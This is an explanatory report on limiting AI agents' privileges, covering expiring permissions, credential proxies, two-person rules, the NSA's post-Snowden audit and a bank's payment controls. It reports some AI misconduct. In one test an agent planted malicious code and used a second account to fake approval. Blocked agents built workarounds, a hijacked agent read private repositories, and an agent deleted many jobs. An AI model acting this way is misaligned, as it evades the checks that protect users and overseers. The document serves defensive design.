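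Noyan evaluated the design using 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments and 15 possible permissions. He trained the classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. At the recommended settings, it wrongly denied at least one permission for 21 of the 100 test tasks. Adding the role ceiling raised that number to 23. With only 100 test tasks, the classifier's true rate of wrong denials could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%.

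Noyan decided beforehand that a usable system should wrongly deny permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. No setting met both requirements. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model that was given only six examples, wrongly denied permissions in 11% of tasks but granted unnecessary ones in 42%. The small classifier granted unnecessary permissions in 23% of tasks at the same settings.

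The security benefit was still large. Noyan gave each permission a risk weight from one to three. The role ceiling alone removed 28% of the total weight, and adding the classifier raised this to 84%. Both figures include wrongly removed permissions. Role ceilings restrict agents least when their users have the broadest access. The ceilings for Engineering and Security kept 26 of the 31 available points, removing 16%, compared with 48% for Legal and Compliance. An administrator's agent would therefore depend almost entirely on the classifier to limit its access.

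The classifier can fail if somebody tampers with the task description, and Noyan tested only legitimate tasks. It also can't limit access more finely than the permissions allow. One permission, which accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants, covered reading any database, whether it held test records or salaries.

Some tasks also have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) looked at the permissions that Google and Microsoft publish for their workplace software. In Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's services, 30% to 33% of tasks had several minimal sets that allowed different operations. For Google, the figure was 3%. Somebody has to choose between these sets using a criterion other than least privilege.

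### Access that expires

Another approach is to grant access only while part of a task needs it. Microsoft recommends giving an agent a minimal role, adding temporary permissions when a job requires them, and removing them automatically afterwards. It warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, built a system of this kind for coding agents, called PORTICO. In one task, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it through to a second:

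1. A written contract gives the agent the first file and its tests. The contract also lists the second file as something the agent may request.
2. The agent asks for the second file. PORTICO checks the contract and issues a temporary handle, a token that works only for that file and purpose.
3. The agent edits the file, and PORTICO runs the tests.
4. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle. If the agent tries to use it again, PORTICO refuses.

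PORTICO relies on events it can observe itself, such as test results, or on a person's authenticated decision, so the agent can't extend its access by saying it hasn't finished.

Santos-Grueiro compared several arrangements on 37 coding tasks, with five runs of each, using a version of the Qwen3-Coder model.

| Access | Tasks completed | Runs that stayed within the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow and fixed | 21% | 100% |
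| Narrow, with temporary grants | 87% | 100% |
| Broad and fixed | 97% | 92% |

Temporary grants recovered most of the work that narrow access had prevented. In a separate test, the agent tried to reuse access it no longer needed. PORTICO refused all ten attempts, while an otherwise identical system that never cancelled access allowed all ten. The test showed that cancellation works, but did not measure how often an agent would misuse leftover access in ordinary work.

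Expiry doesn't prevent mistakes an agent makes while it still has access. No practical time limit would have been short enough to prevent the PocketOS deletion. Information the agent has already read also stays in its context after its access is cancelled. Somebody also has to write the contract and anticipate what the agent might need, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how much work this takes.

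### Putting a price on access

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose a more flexible form of temporary access. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can request more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each extra permission comes as a lease that expires, and holding it uses up some of the agent's budget every minute. The budget refills over time, but if it runs out, the agent loses every permission above the baseline.

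The price per minute is

*cost = s × Σ (h × w)*

where the sum covers every extra permission the agent has. The weight *w* depends on power, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps making requests. The multiplier *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, such as having untrusted content, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change outside systems. With one of those three properties, *s* is 1.5. With two, it is 3, and the system refuses the third at any price.

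In one example, an agent has to fix a failing build in a public code repository. It reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then reads and writes for another six at 14 units a minute, and gives up both permissions when it finishes. This uses 93 units. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

The proposal is also meant to limit an agent hijacked by a prompt injection. In a second example, such an agent still reads eight private repositories before its budget runs out. The forbidden combination prevents the leak, because an agent that has read private data can't publish anything in the same session, even after its access to the data has expired. The same rule would block someone who legitimately wants to move private code into a public project, unless the owner approves an exception.

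The numbers in these examples are illustrative, and nobody has tested the full system. Parkinson and colleagues' experiment with the 544 scenarios did test one part of it, by showing agents a cost for each tool without enforcing a budget. For Qwen3.5-397B, this halved the rate of premature high-privilege choices, from 38% to 19%. But the agent mostly tried every ordinary tool and then used a powerful one, so the share of scenarios it completed without a high-privilege tool rose only from 19% to 22%. Adding an instruction to prefer the least privilege raised that share to 51%. Showing costs seems worthwhile because it takes little effort, but most of the protection would have to come from enforcing the budget.

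### Credentials outside the agent's environment

An agent can't leak or misplace a credential it never has. Claude Code's cloud sessions use a proxy to keep the GitHub credential from the agent, and Clinton describes the same arrangement for every service connected to a remote session of Claude Cowork. The agent sends requests from a temporary sandbox without a login token, and the proxy adds the token on the way out. A second control limits the sandbox to an approved list of destinations.

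Keeping the token outside the sandbox prevents an attacker from stealing it through prompt injection. It also prevents an agent from finding a forgotten token in a file, as long as nobody has copied one into the sandbox.

The agent can still misuse the token through the proxy. If the token can delete a customer record, the agent can request the deletion and the proxy will add the credential. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), which describes a test environment for coding agents, acknowledges a related weakness in that environment's network proxy. That proxy approves destinations, not the particular operations a task needs, so an approved connection to a cloud provider might let an agent delete servers as well as list them. Checking each request would reduce the risk, but the proxy would have to inspect encrypted traffic.

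The protection also covers only what goes through the proxy. Cowork's desktop app can still reach local files and the user's browser directly. A coding agent in an administrator's terminal may be able to use a login already active there.

### Removing the destructive action

The simplest limit is to remove an action from the agent's list of tools. Clinton advises anyone worried about losing the production database to "remove the delete verb from the agent's world entirely". In Cowork, a company's administrators can choose which actions each connector offers, for everyone or for particular roles. They might let an agent draft emails but not send them, or search records but not delete them.

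This limit doesn't depend on a classifier understanding the task or on the agent making good choices. It works even if the user explicitly asks for the deletion.

Withholding a tool fails if the agent has another way to get the same result. An agent without a delete tool might still have a shell, a browser or a general database tool. It might also blank every field in a record, which counts as an edit rather than a deletion. Or it could ask another agent, as Anthropic's incident-response agent did. So the company has to remove every way to get that result, which is easier for an office assistant with five connectors than for a coding agent with a command line.

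### "Clean up the test data"

Suppose an administrator and a junior developer each tell an agent to "clean up the test data". Both mean the records that last week's tests left in the staging database. The junior developer's account can change only staging, but the administrator's can also change production, which contains a table called *test_accounts* that lists customers on free trials.

An agent could easily choose the wrong table. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents on vague instructions for running software systems and found that they overstepped far more often than they succeeded safely. Unclear targets were the main reason they acted on the wrong thing. Signs that an action could do a lot of damage had little effect on whether they acted.

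| Limit | Administrator's agent | Junior developer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | Could delete the customers' accounts | Could delete colleagues' test records |
| Permissions computed from the task | Can't touch production, if the permissions distinguish it from staging | Can still delete the wrong records in staging |
| Access that expires | Can't delete anything after the task, but can delete the wrong records during it | Same |
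| Credentials added by a proxy | Can't steal the administrator's login, but can still use it to delete the accounts | Can't steal the developer's login, and production refuses the deletion |
| No delete action | Can only list records for the administrator to delete, unless it has another route | Can only list records for the developer to delete, unless it has another route |

Computing permissions from the task could make the biggest difference to the administrator, but only if the permissions are finer than Noyan's. If one permission covers changing any database, the classifier will probably grant it to both agents. Only the role ceiling will then protect production, and it stops only the junior developer's agent. A stricter design in *Beyond OAuth* (2026) blocks underspecified requests until they are more precise. Here it would make both users say which test data they meant.

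The limits work better together. The company could create a credential that can only change records in staging, let it expire after 20 minutes and keep it in a proxy. It could replace the delete action with one that moves records to a bin for a week. The most damage either agent could then do is to some test records, which somebody might have to restore. The administrator's broader access would no longer matter for this task, provided the agent couldn't also use the administrator's terminal.

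One remaining difference would be that the administrator may be able to change the limits. If the agent reports that it can't delete something, a busy administrator could give it full access in a minute or two, while the junior developer would have to ask somebody.

### Does high-privilege work need broad access?

One objection is that these limits suit routine work, while administrators' tasks are often varied and urgent. Administrators may not know what access they need until they have found the problem. If so, the limits would work worst for the people whose agents can do the most damage.

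The most direct evidence comes from *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks under three policies. Agents had root access (full control of the machine) under the first policy and ran as ordinary users under the second. The third also restricted which websites they could reach and made most system files read-only. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they found out when a command failed.

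Under the strictest policy, every agent's success rate fell by 7 to 18 percentage points, and costs rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy prohibited. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% without root access and to 65.1% under the strictest policy, so losing root access accounted for most of the drop.

The losses were concentrated where the objection predicts. For 50 tasks, the benchmark's standard solution still worked under the strictest policy, and agents' success rate hardly changed (73.8% to 71.8%). For 32 tasks, the standard solution no longer worked but another one did, and success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On a task that resembles an administrator's job, setting up a web server for code, success fell from 58% to 19%.

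Blocked agents rarely gave up. In a close reading of 200 runs on two tasks, Davidovich and colleagues found that almost all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from its source code. These workarounds are harmless in a test, but an agent that looks for another route after a refusal is more worrying on a system where someone has left a powerful token in a file. An incomplete limit could encourage an agent to find the gaps.

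Noyan's results also give the objection some support. With the classifier switched off, the fixed rules against dangerous combinations blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in Engineering, 22% in Security and 31% in Data and Analytics. They blocked none in the other three departments. The three affected departments had the broadest access, and only their ceilings contained the forbidden pairs. Noyan doesn't break down the classifier's mistakes by department, so it isn't clear whether those also fall mainly on technical staff.

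Santos-Grueiro's temporary grants are more encouraging, but the contracts listed in advance what each agent could request. An administrator dealing with an unfamiliar outage may not be able to write such a list. In further tests, agents completed all 42 tasks when the system didn't cancel access and 31 when it did, partly because some contracts ended access too early.

None of these studies involved real administrators in a real emergency. Together, they suggest that the objection is correct that limits hinder agents on some tasks, but that this doesn't justify giving administrators' agents broad access all the time. Agents can do many tasks almost as well under the limits, and a company can often identify the remaining tasks beforehand by checking whether the usual solution still works.

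Even if the limits work worst for administrators, they may still be most worthwhile there. At the invented company, each administrator runs 1,000 sessions a year and accounts for $200,000 of expected loss. Limits that wrongly denied something in 21% of sessions would interrupt each administrator 210 times a year, or nearly once every working day. If they also prevented half the expected loss, they would be worth having as long as the average interruption cost less than about $480. The same calculation for ordinary staff gives a threshold of 24 cents.

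The answer depends heavily on the damage estimate. If an administrator's average mishap costs $1.1 million instead of $20 million, the break-even cost falls to about $26, which might pay for 15 minutes of an engineer's time. An interruption during a serious outage could easily cost more than the break-even amount under either estimate.

Limiting the agent's access also leaves the administrator's access unchanged. During an outage, an agent could search logs with read-only access, as Anthropic's incident-response agent does, while the administrator makes changes by hand. If the agent needs to make changes in production, the company could let the administrator expand the agent's access for an hour, perhaps with a second person's approval.

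## How would two-person rules work in sensitive settings?

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to impose two-person rules on its system administrators after Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, had taken about 1.5 million documents from the agency's systems, according to *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), the Department of Defense Inspector General's audit of the NSA's response.

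The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced that an administrator could access or move key information only with a second administrator present. According to a news report quoted in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* (Schneier, 2013), the agency had also locked its server rooms so that only a team of two could enter. Alexander warned that the rule would take time to spread because there were some 15,000 sites to fix.

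Alexander also wanted far fewer administrators. Reuters reported in August 2013 that the agency planned to eliminate about 90% of them by automating their work. That would make a two-person rule harder to staff, because it requires a second administrator to be available. Unisys, an IT company, cut its Microsoft administrators from more than 100 to fewer than 15, its security chief says in Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013). Spread over three shifts, that would leave four or five on duty at a time, and fewer during holidays.

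### What the auditors found

The NSA drew up 40 security measures after the leak. In 2016 the inspector general's staff visited four sites and audited seven measures that they considered especially important for controlling insiders.

| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Divide administrators' access into tiers | Done |
| Count administrators and remove access they don't need | Done |
| Require two people to enter data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
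| Require a two-stage login for administrators | Partly done |
| Monitor privileged users with software | Not done effectively |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done, and the number rose |
| Reduce the number of people who may copy data to removable media | Not done, and the number rose |

The rule for machine rooms shows how an organisation can follow a two-person rule without getting much from it. At three of the four sites, the auditors found unlocked server racks, and they judged that the agency wasn't supervising people inside the rooms well enough. Even if two people had to open the door, one of them might then have been able to work on the equipment alone. A company would make the same mistake with agents if a second person approved the start of a session but nobody checked what the agent did afterwards.

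The agency failed to reduce its privileged users partly because it didn't know how many it had. It had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which it no longer had when the auditors asked for it. In the summer of 2013 it removed access from some users and made them apply by email to get it back. The number of privileged users then rose steadily as the agency approved requests, but it used its first count to report a reduction. In June 2015 it told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that some measures the agency considered complete were only partly complete.

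FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that the NSA cut the number of its administrators, which is hard to reconcile with a rising number of privileged users. The agency may have removed some administrators' access while granting it to other people. The government redacted the figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the agency came close to a 90% cut.

The NSA called its progress "a good news story" and pointed out that no single measure could eliminate the threat. The auditors acknowledged that it had also acted quickly after a serious breach. They didn't choose the sites at random or measure whether leaks had become less likely, so the audit is better evidence of how hard these rules are to carry out than of how well they work.

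AI laboratories may find it just as hard. Anthropic does not say how many accounts lost their standing access to model weights and customer data, and the NSA's experience is a good reason to ask.

### Six powers over a training cluster

Suppose an AI laboratory wants two-person rules for a cluster that holds model weights and other sensitive resources. An agent can reach the cluster without entering a machine room, so the rules have to apply to commands. One hypothetical design divides six powers among different groups.

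| Power | Who has it | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Write a job | Researchers on the project | Another person's approval, if the job can reach weights or sensitive data |
| Approve a job | Other researchers on the project | Reading the job and the standing instructions of any agents it starts |
| Delete other people's jobs | Cluster operators | Confirmation by the jobs' owner or a second operator |
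| Exempt someone from monitoring | Security staff | A second member of the security staff, and an end date |
| Change what the logs record | A separate logging team | A second person's approval. Nobody may edit existing entries |
| Restore or delete backups | A separate backup team | Confirmation by the data's owner, and a two-week delay before any deletion |

A person's agents count as that person, so nobody can use one of their agents to approve another's request. Approvers also have to press a physical security key, which an agent can't do by itself. Anthropic already has a similar rule for model weights. Its policy, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, an online index of documents about AI, requires a "hardware authentication device prompt, justification and employee approval" before anyone gets access.

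The key would block a trick that an agent has already tried. In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute test of models' hacking abilities, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. It hid the code inside a genuine bug fix, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. This would have passed as a review under a rule that only counted accounts.

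No one person may combine these powers:

- **Writing and approving the same job.** Researchers can still approve each other's jobs.
- **Running jobs and granting exemptions from monitoring.** Anyone with both could exempt themselves.
- **Deleting other people's jobs and deleting backups.** Together these could turn a day's lost work into a permanent loss.
- **Changing the logs and any of the other five.** Someone who controls the record could hide their use of any other power.

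The last rule complicates backups. If the backup team could restore an old copy of the logs over the current one, it could erase a day's records without editing an entry. The logging team therefore keeps its own copies.

Backups also need a separate login system. Otherwise, the main system's administrator, or an agent using that administrator's account, could join the backup team and delete everything. For the same reason, adding anyone to one of these groups takes two people. The backups include each job's settings and checkpoints (saved copies of a training run that let it resume).

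### Emergency access

If something goes wrong at three in the morning, only one operator may be awake. Making that person wait for a colleague could do more harm than the rule prevents, so the design includes an emergency procedure:

1. The operator presses a security key, gives a reason, and receives one extra power for an hour.
2. The system immediately alerts two colleagues and the security staff.
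3. The logs record every command, in a place the operator can't change.
4. After an hour the power expires, and extending it takes a second person.
5. On the next working day, someone from another team compares the log with the reason the operator gave.

Emergency access can let an operator delete a runaway job or restore a backup, but never delete backups or change logs. Few emergencies would require deleting backups or changing logs within an hour. If a disk fills up, for example, an operator might want to delete old logs, but could pause some jobs instead.

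Anyone on the project can pause a job alone, without emergency access, because a mistaken pause usually wastes little more than some computer time. An agent could have this power too, but the system should limit how many jobs it can pause in an hour, because a malfunctioning agent might pause hundreds.

The operator's agent stays limited to read-only access during the emergency. This slows the response somewhat, but a tired person working alone is poorly placed to supervise an agent with new permissions.

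The review afterwards should also cover how often people use the procedure. If operators use it every week, either the ordinary approvals are too slow or people are bypassing them for convenience.

### The August 2026 case

In the accident that Anthropic reported in August, an unmonitored employee's agents ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The rules would have had very different effects on this case.

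| Rule | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
|---|---|
| A second person must confirm the deletion of other people's jobs | Yes, if the jobs belonged to other people and the second person read the list |
| A second person must approve the original job | Probably not, because nobody had planned the deletion |
| A second person must agree to any exemption from monitoring | No, because the monitors read transcripts afterwards |
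| Nobody may edit the logs | No, but Anthropic could have checked what the agent did |
| A separate team controls the backups | No, but people could have resumed the jobs from their checkpoints |

It is unclear from the public accounts whose jobs the agent deleted. If some belonged to the employee using the agent, a rule about other people's jobs would not have protected them. The cluster should therefore label each job with the session that started it, and let an agent delete only jobs from its own session. Deleting any other job would need confirmation from a person, and from a second person if the job belonged to someone else.

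The option to turn off permission checks also needs a two-person rule. If the cluster had required two people to approve its use, the new agents could not have started with the checks off without that approval, although the checks might not have stopped the deletion either.

The rule about exemptions from monitoring might not have applied in this case. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone had exempted the employee. The monitoring may never have covered them, since its coverage of the sensitive clusters was still incomplete in August. To close that kind of gap, the cluster would also have to refuse agents from any account that the monitoring doesn't cover. That could be inconvenient at first, but it would quickly show which users the monitoring had missed.

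### A bank's payment run

Banks usually already divide duties among employees, partly because of the law. In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and dividing the steps of a payment among employees is a standard control. Bank regulators' security guidelines also require banks to consider dual control and segregation of duties for staff with access to customer information.

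In a typical payment run, one employee maintains the suppliers' account details, another prepares a batch of payments from approved invoices, and a third releases the money. An agent could do all three jobs, and a bank that wants the work done faster might give it all three permissions. A routine check would probably reveal that one account held them all. But if three agents held one permission each, the check might miss that a single administrator could edit all their instructions and so control every step.

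An agent may be most dangerous when it can both change account details and prepare payments. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice with hidden instructions, and the agent that reads it replaces a real supplier's account number with the fraudster's. The agent then prepares a payment for the correct amount, to what looks like the correct supplier. The employee who releases the batch sees nothing wrong, even though the process has three separate steps. To prevent this, the agent that reads invoices should not have permission to change account details. An employee should also confirm each change by calling the supplier on a number the bank already had.

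Several people can also make the same mistake. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but instead sent them almost $900 million. Three people had approved the transaction, as the bank's procedure required. According to Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 ruling in the case, all of them believed that changing one setting in the software would keep the loan's principal inside the bank, but they needed to change three. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't include the amount.

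A fourth person looking at the same screen might well have approved it too. Showing the approvers that $900 million was about to leave the bank would have helped more. An approver on the cluster should likewise see how many jobs a command will delete and who owns them. That information should come from the cluster, not the agent.

The laboratory has a harder task than the bank in one respect, because a researcher's open-ended job may have no record of what ought to happen, equivalent to the invoice against which someone can check a payment's amount and recipient. The bank mainly needs to preserve the separation of duties it already has. For instance, it could let agents prepare payments while people keep control of account details and the release of money.

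### What official guidance asks for

The joint guidance published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate, America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and their partners is much more cautious than either example. It says that organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" (as quoted by a privacy forum). Work on a cluster that holds model weights clearly doesn't qualify, and a bank's payment run probably doesn't either.

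AI laboratories already go well beyond this, so the guidance on riskier actions is more useful to them. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, a law firm's summary, says that each agent should have its own identity and that people should keep meaningful oversight of high-impact or irreversible actions. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended human approval as well as oversight for high-impact or sensitive actions.

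This advice seems to require only one person's approval, and that person could be the agent's operator. An administrator could therefore follow it by approving their own agent's request to delete a production database. Such approval protects against an agent acting on its own, but not against a careless or malicious administrator.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) has a companion report on agents that sets out ten principles, including least privilege, traceable identity, auditability and human oversight. Separation of duties isn't one of the ten, but it would depend on several of them. For example, a system can't verify that two people have taken part unless it can trace each agent to a person.

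The Consensus describes itself as a scientific agreement on research priorities, not a policy document, so it doesn't oblige anyone to adopt these principles. Bengio and colleagues also warn that the evidence behind the principles varies, and that practices for multi-agent systems are among the least settled. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. The August case fits this, since restricting who can delete a job doesn't require a research breakthrough.

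### Whether the law reaches internal use

California's law on frontier AI developers, SB 53, covers models that a company uses only internally. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use and from a model getting around oversight. The framework must also describe how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. Developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

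New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both broadly resemble the California law, so they probably cover internal use in a similar way. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which could help with the problem seen at the NSA, which had judged its own measures complete.

None of the three laws appears to require two-person approval. If a laboratory promised it in its published framework, California could then penalize the laboratory for breaking that promise. The risk of a penalty might discourage laboratories from promising anything so specific.

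The laws also target much larger harms than the accident on Anthropic's cluster. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Deleting many jobs probably wouldn't count, even though the same gap in monitoring could have hidden something worse.

### Delay and inattention

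The staff time a two-person rule requires depends mostly on how many actions it covers. The ten administrators at the invented company together run 10,000 sessions a year. If each session had 40 consequential steps and a second person took a minute to approve each one, the company would need 400,000 approvals a year. That would take about 6,700 hours, the work of nearly four full-time employees.

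Requiring approval only for irreversible actions makes a two-person rule far cheaper. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions a year and one in 50 includes such an action, which means 200 approvals. If each takes ten minutes of the second person's time and half an hour of the administrator's, the total is about 133 hours a year, or about $13,000 at $100 an hour.

Even an inattentive reviewer could be worth the cost. The administrators' expected loss was $2 million a year, and this estimate assumes for simplicity that all of it comes from these irreversible actions. A reviewer who stopped only 13.6% of the harmful ones, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, would save about $270,000 a year. If an average mishap cost $1.1 million instead of $20 million, the reviewer would save about $15,000 a year, barely enough to cover the cost.

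A second person might do better than the testers, because they would see less than one request a day instead of dozens in an hour. They might also do worse, because they would know less about the task than the administrator who made the request.

If only irreversible actions need approval, someone has to decide which actions those are, and some look harmless. Cutting the time a company keeps its backups from 30 days to one may delete 29 days of copies before an administrator changes the setting back. It looks harmless because it deletes nothing that anyone is using and the setting takes only a minute to restore. Changes to backups, logs and monitoring should therefore always need a second person's approval. Companies can often make other actions reversible so that they don't need approval.

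Reviewers may also fall behind. Anthropic uses automated monitors to check the environments in which its models train (the tasks they practise on and how it scores them) and flag faulty ones for a person to judge. By spring 2026, faults were arriving faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use. In April it froze changes to these environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and it flagged problems in more than 10% of them.

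These reviews covered training tasks, not an administrator's commands, but they suggest that a laboratory shouldn't assume its staff will keep up. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. A company could also occasionally send approvers a fake request that they should refuse, much as Anthropic did with its testers, to measure how often they catch dangerous ones. Rotating the approvers might help too, since two colleagues who approve each other's requests every day have an obvious reason to avoid refusing one.

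### Teams without a second person

The cluster design can work with as few as three people. One could write jobs and delete other people's, a second could approve jobs, grant exemptions and look after the backups, and a third could control the logs. They would have to confirm each other's requests, and if one was ill, much of the work would stop or go through the emergency procedure. Two people aren't enough, because whoever controls the logs may not write or approve jobs, so the other person would have to do both.

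A company with one engineer can't follow a two-person rule by itself. Having a colleague approve requests they don't understand would add very little protection. An outside contractor could give the second approval for the few actions that would destroy the business, but the company would then have to trust another person, who might not answer at night.

A delay can provide much of the same protection against honest mistakes as a two-person rule. If Railway's 48-hour delay had applied to the request from PocketOS's agent, Crane could have cancelled the deletion before losing any data. A delay wouldn't stop someone willing to wait two days to destroy the database, unless somebody else also received the warning. It also doesn't help with a payment or a leak, where the harm happens as soon as the money or data leaves. A small company may be better off keeping its agents away from those actions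 altogether.
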